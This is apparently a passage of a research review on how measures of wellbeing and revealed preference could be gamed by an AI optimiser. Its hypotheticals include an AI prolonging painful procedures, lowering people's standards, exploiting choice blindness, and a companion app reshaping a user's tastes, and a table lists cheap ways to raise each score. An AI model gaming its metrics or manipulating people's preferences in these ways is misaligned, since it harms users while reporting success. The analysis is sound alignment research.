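An AI running the procedure with the objective of reducing remembered pain would choose the long version. With more control, it could cause much more suffering. Suppose working very slowly would lower the worst pain from 8 to 7 but prolong the pain considerably, giving ratings of 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 1. The total pain would be 36 and the average of peak and end would be 4. The patient would suffer more than twice as much as in the short version but remember the procedure as half as bad.

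The same objective gives an AI no reason to make pleasures last. Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people short plotless films, some of them pleasant, such as penguins at play. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other, and length had no separate effect on how people rated the film afterwards. An AI scored on Helen's memory of her holiday could therefore send her home on Wednesday without lowering its score, as long as she had already had the best day and Tuesday evening was lovely.

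Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results on the peak-end rule and found strong support for it. The peak and end of an experience correlated at 0.58 with people's later judgement of it, while the effect of duration was close to zero. The plain average of all the moments predicted those judgements about as well. But an average ignores duration too. The average pain is 5 in the short version of the procedure and 4.75 in the long one, so an AI minimising average pain would still prolong the procedure.

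The rule also holds outside the laboratory, though less uniformly. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) compared 131,575 reports from 1,889 people in everyday life with their later ratings of the whole period. Peaks and endings had more influence than they should have, but how much depended on the wording of the later question, so better questions might reduce the bias. Kahneman and colleagues also expect people to take duration into account when an experience lasts far longer than they anticipated. This limits how far the AI could prolong a medical procedure without its length affecting the patient's memory of it, but the AI could still add many minutes before the length seemed unusual.

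### Colonoscopies

Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in patients having a colonoscopy. The patients rated their pain every minute and afterwards judged the total amount. Their judgements tracked how bad the pain was at its worst and during the last three minutes. The examinations lasted from four minutes to over an hour, but patients did not remember the long ones as particularly bad. Doctors and nurses who had watched made the same error.

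That study could not show that changing the ending would change the memory. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested this in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end, which is uncomfortable but hurts less than having it moved around. Nobody told the patients which ending they were getting.

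| | Usual ending | Added ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rank among eight unpleasant experiences (8 = worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The differences in pain and memory were statistically significant, but the difference in how many patients returned became significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and what the doctors had found. The trial is also weaker evidence than the cold-water study that people will remember an experience with more total pain as less painful. Patients in the group with the added ending may not have suffered more in total, because their procedures were only about a minute longer on average and their average pain was slightly lower (3.5 against 3.7).

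Improving the memory may also have been the right thing to do. Colonoscopies can find cancer early, and patients who ranked the experience as the worst on the list were less likely to come back than those who ranked it as the best. A few minutes of mild discomfort would be worth it if a cancer were caught in time. Dreading the next examination for years is also unpleasant, and a complete sum of a person's momentary feelings would include that dread. An AI that cared about wellbeing would therefore have to consider how memories affect later feelings and behaviour, but it could not trust them as a record of how much a person had suffered.

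### Income, feelings and life satisfaction

People's overall judgements of their lives can also differ from how they feel day to day. In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, Kahneman and Deaton (2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily telephone survey of Americans. To measure feelings, the interviewers asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether the person had felt happy, worried or sad for much of it. To measure something close to life satisfaction, they asked people to place their life on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

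Feelings and ladder ratings were associated with different circumstances. Kahneman and Deaton compared each association with the gap between people with incomes above and below $4,000 a month. (Those above it earned about four times as much.) Spending a day without seeing or talking to any friends or family was associated with a drop in positive feelings seven times as large as the gap in those feelings between the two income groups. The drop in ladder ratings was only three quarters as large as the income groups' gap in ratings. The contrast was similar for headaches. A college degree was associated with a higher place on the ladder but almost no difference in feelings. Part of the contrast may come from the survey, because the questions about headaches and company covered the same day as the questions about feelings. Still, an AI trying to improve people's feelings would treat headaches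 and help people spend time with friends, while one trying to raise their ladder ratings would do better to increase their incomes and send them to college.

Kahneman and Deaton are better known for finding that people with higher incomes placed themselves higher on the ladder across the whole income range, but that their daily feelings stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. If this was right, an AI could keep raising life satisfaction in a rich country by increasing incomes already above that level, without making anyone's day more pleasant.

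*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) found no such plateau. Killingsworth collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans by asking them on their phones how they felt at that moment, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Feelings improved with the logarithm of income just as steeply above $80,000 as below it. Killingsworth suggested that the yes-or-no questions had hidden this improvement. People who already answer yes to having been happy yesterday cannot report becoming happier, and over 80 per cent of the answers from people on higher incomes were already at the maximum.

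Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a go-between. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three concluded that both men had been partly right. Among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people, feelings improved with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off, perhaps because money does little for heartbreak or clinical depression. Everyone else's feelings kept improving, and among the happiest 30 per cent they improved faster above $100,000 than below it. The yes-or-no questions measured unhappiness well, but Kahneman and Deaton had taken them for a measure of happiness.

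Two papers criticise the reconciliation. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, reanalysed the data without assuming a threshold at $100,000 and found no strong evidence of any levelling off. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, object that the data compare different people at different incomes, so they cannot show how a pay rise would affect an unhappy person who already earns $100,000.

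Lotteries provide better evidence on that question because they distribute money at random. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by only 0.037 standard deviations. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and could have been zero. But players rated how happy they were "all things considered", a wording that also invites an overall judgement, so the happiness result is only indirect evidence about momentary feelings.

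Feelings and life satisfaction are therefore less separate than the $75,000 plateau suggested. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a 2026 study of 33 European countries, found that economic growth went with better feelings as well as higher life satisfaction, and suggests that poor measures of emotion may partly explain why earlier studies missed this. Still, income in Killingsworth's data had a correlation of 0.17 with life satisfaction and only 0.09 with momentary feelings. *The interplay of domain- and life satisfaction in predicting life events* notes that, in other surveys, circumstances and events are more closely related to life satisfaction, and personality to feelings. A machine trying to improve people's feelings might therefore get further by altering their temperament than by improving their circumstances.

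For an optimiser, the flaw in the yes-or-no questions matters more than the argument about income. An optimiser scored on these questions would gain nothing by making a fairly happy person very happy. It would score best by lifting as many people as possible just past the point where they answer yes.

### Hedonic adaptation

Changes that make people feel better may not do so for long. According to the theory of the hedonic treadmill, people soon adapt to good and bad events and return to their usual level of happiness, so nobody can make them happier in the long run. Early evidence for the theory came mostly from comparing different people at a single point in time. The best-known example is Philip Brickman's study of lottery winners and people with spinal injuries, which *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* describes as among the most cited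 in the field.

Later researchers followed the same people for years and found that adaptation is often incomplete. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill*, kept the idea that people have a usual level of happiness, or set point, but concluded that set points differ from person to person and can change. Some people return to their set point after the same kind of event that permanently changes other people's.

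How completely people adapt also depends on the event. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes research in which people adapted completely to marriage, but not to unemployment or severe disability, even after many years. The Swedish lottery winners' gain in life satisfaction showed no sign of fading. Researchers disagree about divorce and the death of a spouse. *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* cites an analysis of many studies in which both caused lasting declines, while *A Summary of Current Findings on Quality of Life Domains* cites a study in which neither had a long-term effect. Both the analysis and the study found that unemployment does lasting harm.

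A designer who wanted to avoid rewarding fleeting pleasures might score an AI on how people rate their lives five years later. But if people adapt completely to marriage by then, the AI would get no credit for helping anyone marry. It would also get none for preventing misfortunes that people get over within five years, however bad the first two were. A score based on immediate reactions has the opposite fault, because it gives full credit for a new car that the owner will hardly notice a few months later.

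When a rating recovers, it is also hard to tell why. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that psychologists have treated adaptation too much like getting used to a smell, when it is a range of processes, including changes in judgement, coping strategies and support from other people. A keen footballer might rate his life 7, lose the use of his legs and rate it 7 again five years later. He may have worked hard to build a life as good as the old one. Or he may feel worse than before and now use 7 for a life he would once have called a 5.

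### What the numbers mean

The footballer's case illustrates a general problem with ratings. A person who chooses 3 on a three-point scale is saying that they feel better than someone who chooses 2, or than they would at 2 themselves, but not how much better. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, a 2019 paper by the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang, argues that researchers can almost never use such answers to establish which of two groups is happier on average.

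Suppose an AI has to choose between two policies for a town, whose residents will rate their happiness as 1 ("not too happy"), 2 ("pretty happy") or 3 ("very happy"). Under the unequal policy, 40 per cent would answer 1 and 60 per cent would answer 3. Under the equal policy, everyone would answer 2. The average rating is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 under the unequal policy and 2 under the equal one, so an AI that maximises the average chooses the unequal policy.

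But nobody has shown that "pretty happy" lies exactly halfway between the other two answers. If being pretty happy is much closer to being very happy, the programmer might count it as 2.5. The equal policy then wins by 2.5 to 2.2, although nobody's feelings or answers have changed. Any value above 2.2 for the middle answer gives the same result. A programmer who numbered the answers 1, 2 and 3 would have made 40 per cent of the town miserable, probably without realising that the numbering was a choice.

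Bond and Lang examined nine well-known areas of happiness research and reversed the standard result in each by stretching the scale in ways they considered plausible. They also found evidence that different groups use the scale differently. If so, recoding everyone's answers in the same way would not solve the problem.

Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald gave the best-known reply in 2022. They tested whether people's ratings predict what they do next, using about 700,000 observations collected over four decades in Britain, Germany and Australia. People who gave low ratings were more likely to leave their job, partner or neighbourhood, and to end up in hospital. A single rating predicted these outcomes better than a combined set of economic and social facts about the person. Each step down the scale went with a roughly similar increase in the chance of leaving.

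This is good evidence that the ratings contain real information and that most people spread their answers over the scale fairly regularly. It doesn't completely answer Bond and Lang, because the chance of leaving a job may not rise in a straight line with unhappiness. A person might put up with a lot of misery before quitting. Kaiser and Oswald also studied surveys that nobody was trying to influence. Ratings that predict divorce in such surveys might stop predicting it once a powerful AI tried to raise them, just as exam marks become less informative when teachers drill pupils for the exam.

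More recent work has tried to measure how people use scales instead of assuming it. In 2023 Daniel Benjamin and colleagues gave about 3,350 people online a set of calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone. People differed widely in how they used the scale, and correcting for those differences changed the conclusions of some standard analyses but not others. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik argued in 2025 that people also keep reinterpreting the scale as the world around them changes. They used old American surveys that had asked people to rate their past lives as well as their present ones. After correcting for the shift, they concluded that Americans' wellbeing had risen substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, although the ordinary ratings hardly moved in that period.

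The wording of a question can matter as much as the scale. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* reports a survey of 2,966 people in 19 small communities, most with an estimated income of less than $1,000 per person a year. People rated their satisfaction with life at 6.8 out of 10 on average, and four communities averaged above 8. In a worldwide survey that uses the ladder question, only rich countries score that high. The communities may be happier than poor countries in general, but the wording may also explain part of the difference, because another international survey that asks about satisfaction also finds more high ratings in poor countries than the ladder does. An AI trying to show progress in those countries could produce some of it by switching from the ladder to a question about satisfaction.

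### Using several measures at once

A designer could make cheating harder by scoring an AI on several measures together. If the score included both the patient's memory of a colonoscopy and the minute-by-minute pain, dragging out the procedure would improve the memory part but worsen the pain part. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose a broader index covering many aspects of life, which they say is not ready for use as a reward function (see "Proposed targets other than pleasure and present desires").

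Someone still has to decide how much a minute of pain counts against a bad memory of it, and the evidence so far does not settle that. The answer depends partly on what matters in a life, and Helen might have no firm view on that. Combining measures also gives little protection against a method that raises all of them at once, such as lowering a person's standards ("Raising wellbeing scores by changing the person") or exploiting choice blindness, people's tendency to defend choices they never made ("Inferring what people want from their choices and reports").

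The table lists an easy way to raise each measure without improving anyone's life. All of them work even if people answer every question honestly.

| Measure | What it captures | Cheapest way to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings at random moments | How good or bad the person feels right then | Fill the day with easy pleasures and remove anything difficult, even if it would pay off later |
| Yes-or-no questions about yesterday | Whether the person felt an emotion for much of the day | Lift people just over the line and then ignore them |
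| Memory of an experience | Mainly its most intense moment and its ending | Add a milder ending to a painful experience, however long it takes |
| Life satisfaction | How the person's life compares with their own standard | Lower the standard |
| Ratings several years after an event | Whatever effect remains after adaptation | Neglect any misfortune that people eventually get over |
| Average rating of a whole population | People's answers, after a programmer has turned them into numbers | Sacrifice some people to move others into the answer that earns the most points |

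## Inferring what people want from their choices and reports

A designer who accepts desire-satisfaction theory could ignore ratings of happiness and tell an AI to give people what they want. The AI would then have to find out what people want by asking them or by watching what they choose. Economists mostly rely on choices, from which they infer what they call revealed preferences. This method assumes that people choose rationally, and asking assumes that people know what they want and why, but neither assumption is safe.

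### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to test how well people know the reasons for their own choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the decision. For three of the pairs, he used a hidden second card to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen.

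Participants noticed 46 of the 354 switches at the time, or 13 per cent. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to at most 26 per cent. People noticed more switches when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Johansson and colleagues named this failure to notice "choice blindness".

Participants explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as choices they had made. They must have invented some of the explanations, as when a person who had picked a blonde said the reason was dark hair. Other explanations fit only the original choice, as when someone praised a solemn woman's smile.

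Muehlhauser and Helm begin their psychological evidence with this experiment (they wrongly describe the participants as men, but 70 were women). They conclude that we infer our own desires much as we infer other people's, and that we are often wrong.

Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a computerised version in Singapore, where participants noticed 16.9 per cent of the switches at the time. Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found choice blindness for jam and tea. Participants chose between two samples, then tried their choice again after the experimenter secretly swapped the containers' contents. They noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

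The participants may not have been blind to their choices, however. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the switch and don't mention it. They asked 41 people to choose between colour photographs on a computer, and showed them the wrong one in eight of 30 trials. Participants reported 56 per cent of these switches at the time. When they later saw all the pairs again, they correctly picked out 83 per cent of the switches they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at unreported switches, a sign of surprise. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, while most of those who never complained assumed the switches were part of the experiment.

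A second group saw black-and-white faces, which were closer to the original photographs, and picked out only 29 per cent of the switches they had not reported. Grassi and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar faces are simply hard to remember. They also accept that their results may not fully apply to card tricks, since people can blame a computer more easily than their own eyes.

People's trust in the experimenter also matters. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues interrupted some students' sessions with a fake error message and sent in an actor who either fixed it confidently or floundered. When a face was next switched, 44 per cent of the students who had seen him flounder reported the switch, compared with 11 per cent of those who had seen him succeed and 13 per cent of those with no interruption. The difference was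 no longer statistically significant by the following switch.

These results weaken Muehlhauser and Helm's inference, because someone who doesn't report a switch may still know what they wanted. But they leave a problem for a designer who plans to ask people what they want. Of the ten people in the photograph experiment who never reported a switch, eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. An AI that recorded those reasons would learn something false, whether the speaker was mistaken or only being polite.

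An AI scored on whether people endorse what they receive could also exploit the effect by giving them something they didn't choose, telling them they had chosen it and asking them to explain why. In the Singapore experiment, people came to prefer the faces they were led to believe they had chosen, although the change lasted minutes rather than days. The AI's tactic would work best for things people hardly care about. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children noticed about 85 per cent of switches between familiar brands of chocolate.

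People can also make the opposite mistake. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that participants confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action. This error also changed their later preferences.

Muehlhauser and Helm's other example of invented reasons comes from a split-brain patient, whose hemispheres could no longer communicate directly. Researchers showed the word "walk" to his right hemisphere, and he stood up and walked away. When they asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. This answer came from his left hemisphere, which had not seen the word. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga attributed such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that makes up reasons for what a person does. The case shows that a person can sincerely give a false reason, but not how often people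 with intact brains do so, since their speaking hemisphere normally has the information this patient's lacked.

### Framing and failed replications

Choices can change with the wording of the options. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Some participants read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72 per cent of them chose the first. Others read that 400 people would die under the first programme and that there was a one-third chance that nobody would die under the second. Only 22 per cent of them chose the first, although the options were the same.

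The Many Labs project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments with thousands of people, found this framing effect again in 2014, at roughly half its original size. An AI that asked people whether they preferred certainty could therefore get either answer depending on the wording, and an AI scored on getting people to agree would choose the wording that got more agreement.

Later research has weakened some of Muehlhauser and Helm's other evidence. They wrote that our moral judgements change significantly when we can smell fresh bread, when a room contains a trace of novelty fart spray too faint to notice, and when we feel clean. Researchers later pooled 50 published and unpublished studies in which people made moral judgements after being disgusted. Disgust made the judgements harsher by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, with the strongest effect for tastes and smells.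 The overall effect disappeared when the researchers corrected for a likely bias towards publishing positive results.

The evidence on cleanliness is no better. Schnall, Benton and Harvey found in two experiments that people judge wrongdoing less severely after washing their hands or thinking about cleanliness. *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* reports direct replications of both experiments, which used the original materials and samples large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size. They found no evidence of one. (Muehlhauser and Helm cite a different study on feeling clean.) Huang (2014), in *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments? Response effort moderates the effect*, defends a narrower version, in which the effect depends on how much effort people put into their answers. Because this condition was proposed after a failed replication,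 it needs separate testing.

Muehlhauser and Helm's conclusion that our desires and values are hard to specify still holds, but psychology supports it less than they thought. If smells barely affect moral judgements, people's values are steadier than Muehlhauser and Helm supposed, which makes a programmer's task slightly easier. But framing effects are enough to show that nobody could simply read one consistent set of preferences from people's choices. A more general argument that values are hard to specify does not depend on any of these experiments.

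### Four explanations for taking the cake

Suppose Carol takes a slice of cake whenever someone offers her one. An AI trying to satisfy her desires needs to know why, but several explanations fit her behavior.

| Explanation | What Carol wants | How she chooses | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy cake-lover | Cake | Picks what she wants most | Bring more cake |
| Dieter with a weak will | To avoid cake | Gives in to temptation | Keep cake out of sight |
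| Perverse chooser | To avoid cake | Picks what she wants least | Give her the opposite of what she picks |
| Creature of reflex | Nothing | Takes cake regardless of what she wants | Nothing would help or harm her |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can never decide between such explanations. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a machine works out a person's goals by observing the person. They describe a person with three terms:

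- The reward function *R* gives a number for how much the person wants each action in each situation.
- The planner *p* turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and weaknesses.
- The policy *π* is what the person would do in every possible situation.

An explanation fits if *p*(*R*) = *π*, meaning that someone with wants *R* and way of choosing *p* would behave as the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any reward function, some planner makes it fit. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is, as in the last row of the table.

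Watching Carol for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes that the AI knows exactly what she would do in every situation. If she joins a slimming club, that suggests she is a dieter, but she could also be a happy cake-lover who made a mistake by joining, perhaps under pressure from her sister.

The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by regret, which is how much worse a course of action turns out than the best one available. Using an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits Carol's behaviour would make its regret at least half the largest regret possible.

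*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes an experiment in which real children resemble the perverse chooser. The children see one tray with five treats and another with two, and know that they will get the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats anyway. An AI that took their choices at face value would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

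### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this principle rules out the odd explanations of Carol's behaviour. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce all of Carol's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a program that simply lists what she does. Suppose that program takes 1,000 lines (the numbers here are invented). A programmer could turn it into an explanation in which Carol is perfectly rational by adding perhaps five lines, which give her a reward of 1 for doing whatever she does and 0 for anything else. An explanation in which she acts purely on reflex is about as short. A realistic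 explanation has to include how much tiredness weakens her resolve, and whether the smell of baking weakens it more than the sight of a cake does. It might take 1,200 lines, so someone applying Occam's razor would reject it.

In a talk about the result, Armstrong gives "humans are fully rational" as a typical simplest explanation. On that view, every decision anyone makes is the best they could have made. An AI that accepted this view would conclude that a man who forgot his wedding anniversary had wanted to forget it.

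Simplicity also fails to distinguish a person's wants from their exact opposite. If we take any explanation, reverse all the wants, and make the planner aim for the reverse of what it is given, the two changes cancel out. The behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by only a line or two.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd explanations are among the simplest if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are longer. One reason they give is that biases are hard to describe exactly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically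 different ways, so a realistic explanation of Carol would depend partly on the culture of the person giving it.

Two explanations that predict the same behaviour from Carol can imply opposite actions for an AI that tries to help her. One could object that this argument proves too much, since scientists can also construct rival theories that make identical predictions, and science manages well enough. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* answers that it doesn't matter which of two such theories one uses for prediction.

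When a person's behaviour fits more than one motive, looking inside the person might show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only an unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is betting as if he holds them. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe from his confidence that he has the cards. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading the code could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. For a human Alice, researchers would first have to know which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

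### One user with two selves

Websites that recommend posts and videos face Carol's problem on a large scale, because they observe what users do but have little data on whether users found it worthwhile. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a site to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

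In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After every item, the impulsive self moves on to the next one if the last was tempting enough. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to visit the site at all, knowing that the impulsive self may keep the user there too long. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
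- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive self to continue, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness.

If the user visits, the averages are:

items per session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

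The first part of each formula covers the time when the reflective self is interested, and the second covers the time after that, when only the impulsive self keeps the user there. If the net value would be negative, the user stays away.

Suppose that each video is worth 2 while the user is still interested, and that the time is worth 1 elsewhere.

| Videos on offer | *q* | *p* | Videos per session | Net value |
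|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A little moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will put up with | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The site can double the average session to ten videos either by making the videos interesting for longer or by making them as moreish as possible. The first change doubles what the user gains and the second reduces it to zero, but the site cannot tell from session length which has happened. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a site can change only the moreishness of its content, the level that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net value of zero. If the site goes slightly beyond that level, a user who had seemed keener than ever suddenly quits.

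In the model, the site's operators want users to be happy and have no interest in advertising revenue. They fail because they assume that what people do is what they want. A well-intentioned AI could make the same mistake while choosing from a far wider range of things to offer.

Content that tempts users to keep going may also be more worthwhile, in which case longer sessions are good for them up to a point. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that sites combine models of behaviour with other data, even in small amounts, to find out whether this is true of their content.

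Their model avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming an answer to it. It counts the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual preferences and treats the impulsive self as an obstacle to them. This is reasonable for someone who regrets wasting an evening, but more doubtful for an anxious student whose reflective self never allows any time off.

### How people understand one another

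Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to human observers as well as machines, yet people infer what others want all the time and often agree. If Carol sighs, says "I really shouldn't" and takes the cake, most of her friends will think she is trying to eat less. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable choice. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone. They regard their result as "no reason for despair", because a few such assumptions might be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data.

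Such assumptions also help people apply old preferences to new circumstances. American law once held that a landowner owned everything above the land, without limit. After the aeroplane was invented, Sotala writes, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1946. The change gave everyone a way to travel while taking little from owners that mattered to them. An AI that knew landowners had always insisted on unlimited ownership, but not why, would have had no basis for this judgement.

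If language models have learned human values from text, as Heylighen argues, they may also have learned these assumptions. The theorem still applies, because writing is also behaviour and an AI still has to assume that Carol means what she says. But developers can build in that assumption by training a model to explain people's behaviour the way other people do.

The explanations may then contain human mistakes. In 2024 Ryan Liu and colleagues compared several leading language models with a large set of real human decisions. The models predicted that people would choose more rationally than they do. But when the models inferred what someone wanted from that person's choices, their answers closely matched those of human observers, who also tend to assume that others are rational. Even if newer models predict people's decisions better, a model that learns to explain behaviour as ordinary observers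 do may also tend to mistake a weakness for a preference, as the party host does by refilling the bowl.

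## Raising wellbeing scores by changing the person

An AI that knew exactly what people want could still satisfy them in a way they would reject, by changing what they want. Most goals don't allow this. Whether a house has been heated to 20 degrees, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. But satisfaction depends on people's own preferences and standards, which a machine can change along with the rest of the world. In Muehlhauser and Helm's thought experiment, the superoptimiser does this by rewiring people to want only to lie quietly on the ground. Measuring satisfaction more accurately would not reveal the problem, because the rewired people really are satisfied.

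### Adaptive preferences

People also adjust their wants to their circumstances without a machine's influence. In a fable by La Fontaine, a starving fox sees ripe grapes on a high trellis, cannot reach them and declares them too green. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), calls such preferences adaptive. They are a problem for the view that a just society satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing when he is denied grapes he thinks are sour, yet he thinks so only because he cannot have them. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, the fox changes his preference unconsciously, to escape the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

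Elster argues that if preferences adapted without limit, whatever we did would satisfy them, so an instruction to satisfy people would give no guidance. This is an extreme case for a human government because people adapt only so far, but a machine that could rewire people could bring it about.

In *The Standard of Living* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion or propaganda has made content. Sen denies that the man is doing well. The man's desires are no better a guide to his wellbeing, since people in hopeless situations "may have the courage to desire little". An AI that helped whoever wanted help most would therefore neglect such people and favour the confident.

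Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but something women have to put up with. She eventually left, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. If an AI had asked the younger Vasanti what she wanted, she might not have mentioned the rights she now insists on.

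Adaptation can also be sensible. La Fontaine ends his fable by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining, and a footballer who loses the use of his legs may be wise to find other things to want. Sen observes that people can learn to be happy without something and still value it, whereas the fox's contentment depends on a false belief about the grapes.

### Rosa and the companion app

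Suppose Rosa moves to a new city, where she has ten free evenings a month, and downloads a companion app, a chatbot designed to talk like a friend. The app's objective is her satisfaction, and it can follow one of two plans. Under the friends plan, it encourages her to go out, and she spends six evenings with friends and four with the app. Under the app plan, it leads her to prefer its company, and she spends all ten evenings with it.

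Rosa currently values an evening with friends at 8 and an evening with the app at 2 (the numbers are invented). The app plan would change these values to 3 and 9.

| | Judged by Rosa as she is now | Judged by the Rosa who prefers the app |
|---|---|---|
| Friends plan | 6 × 8 + 4 × 2 = 56 | 6 × 3 + 4 × 9 = 54 |
| App plan | 10 × 2 = 20 | 10 × 9 = 90 |

Rosa as she is now prefers the friends plan by 36 points. The changed Rosa prefers the app plan, also by 36 points.

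If the app asks Rosa every month how satisfied she is, the friends plan scores 56 each time. The app plan scores only 20 in the first month, before her tastes have changed, and 90 each month after that. The friends plan leads by 112 to 110 after two months but trails by 168 to 200 after three. An app that plans at least three months ahead will therefore choose to change her tastes.

A hedonist might see nothing wrong with this, provided Rosa really enjoys her evenings more. The example is more awkward for desire-satisfaction theorists, who have to decide which desires count when a person's desires change.

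### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general account of this problem. Engineers commonly describe an AI's task by listing the possible states of the world, the actions available and how each action changes the state. A fixed reward function then scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, *θ*, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges what happens. The AI's actions can now change *θ* as well as the world, and the total score becomes:

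total reward = Σ *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>(each step)

The formula does not specify which *θ* to use when evaluating each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find that each either risks rewarding unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The table applies their definitions to Rosa.

| Definition | Whose preferences count | Plan for Rosa | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at each moment | App, if it plans three months ahead | Rewards making people easier to please |
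| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | App | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Friends | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Friends, if she would have stayed the same | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
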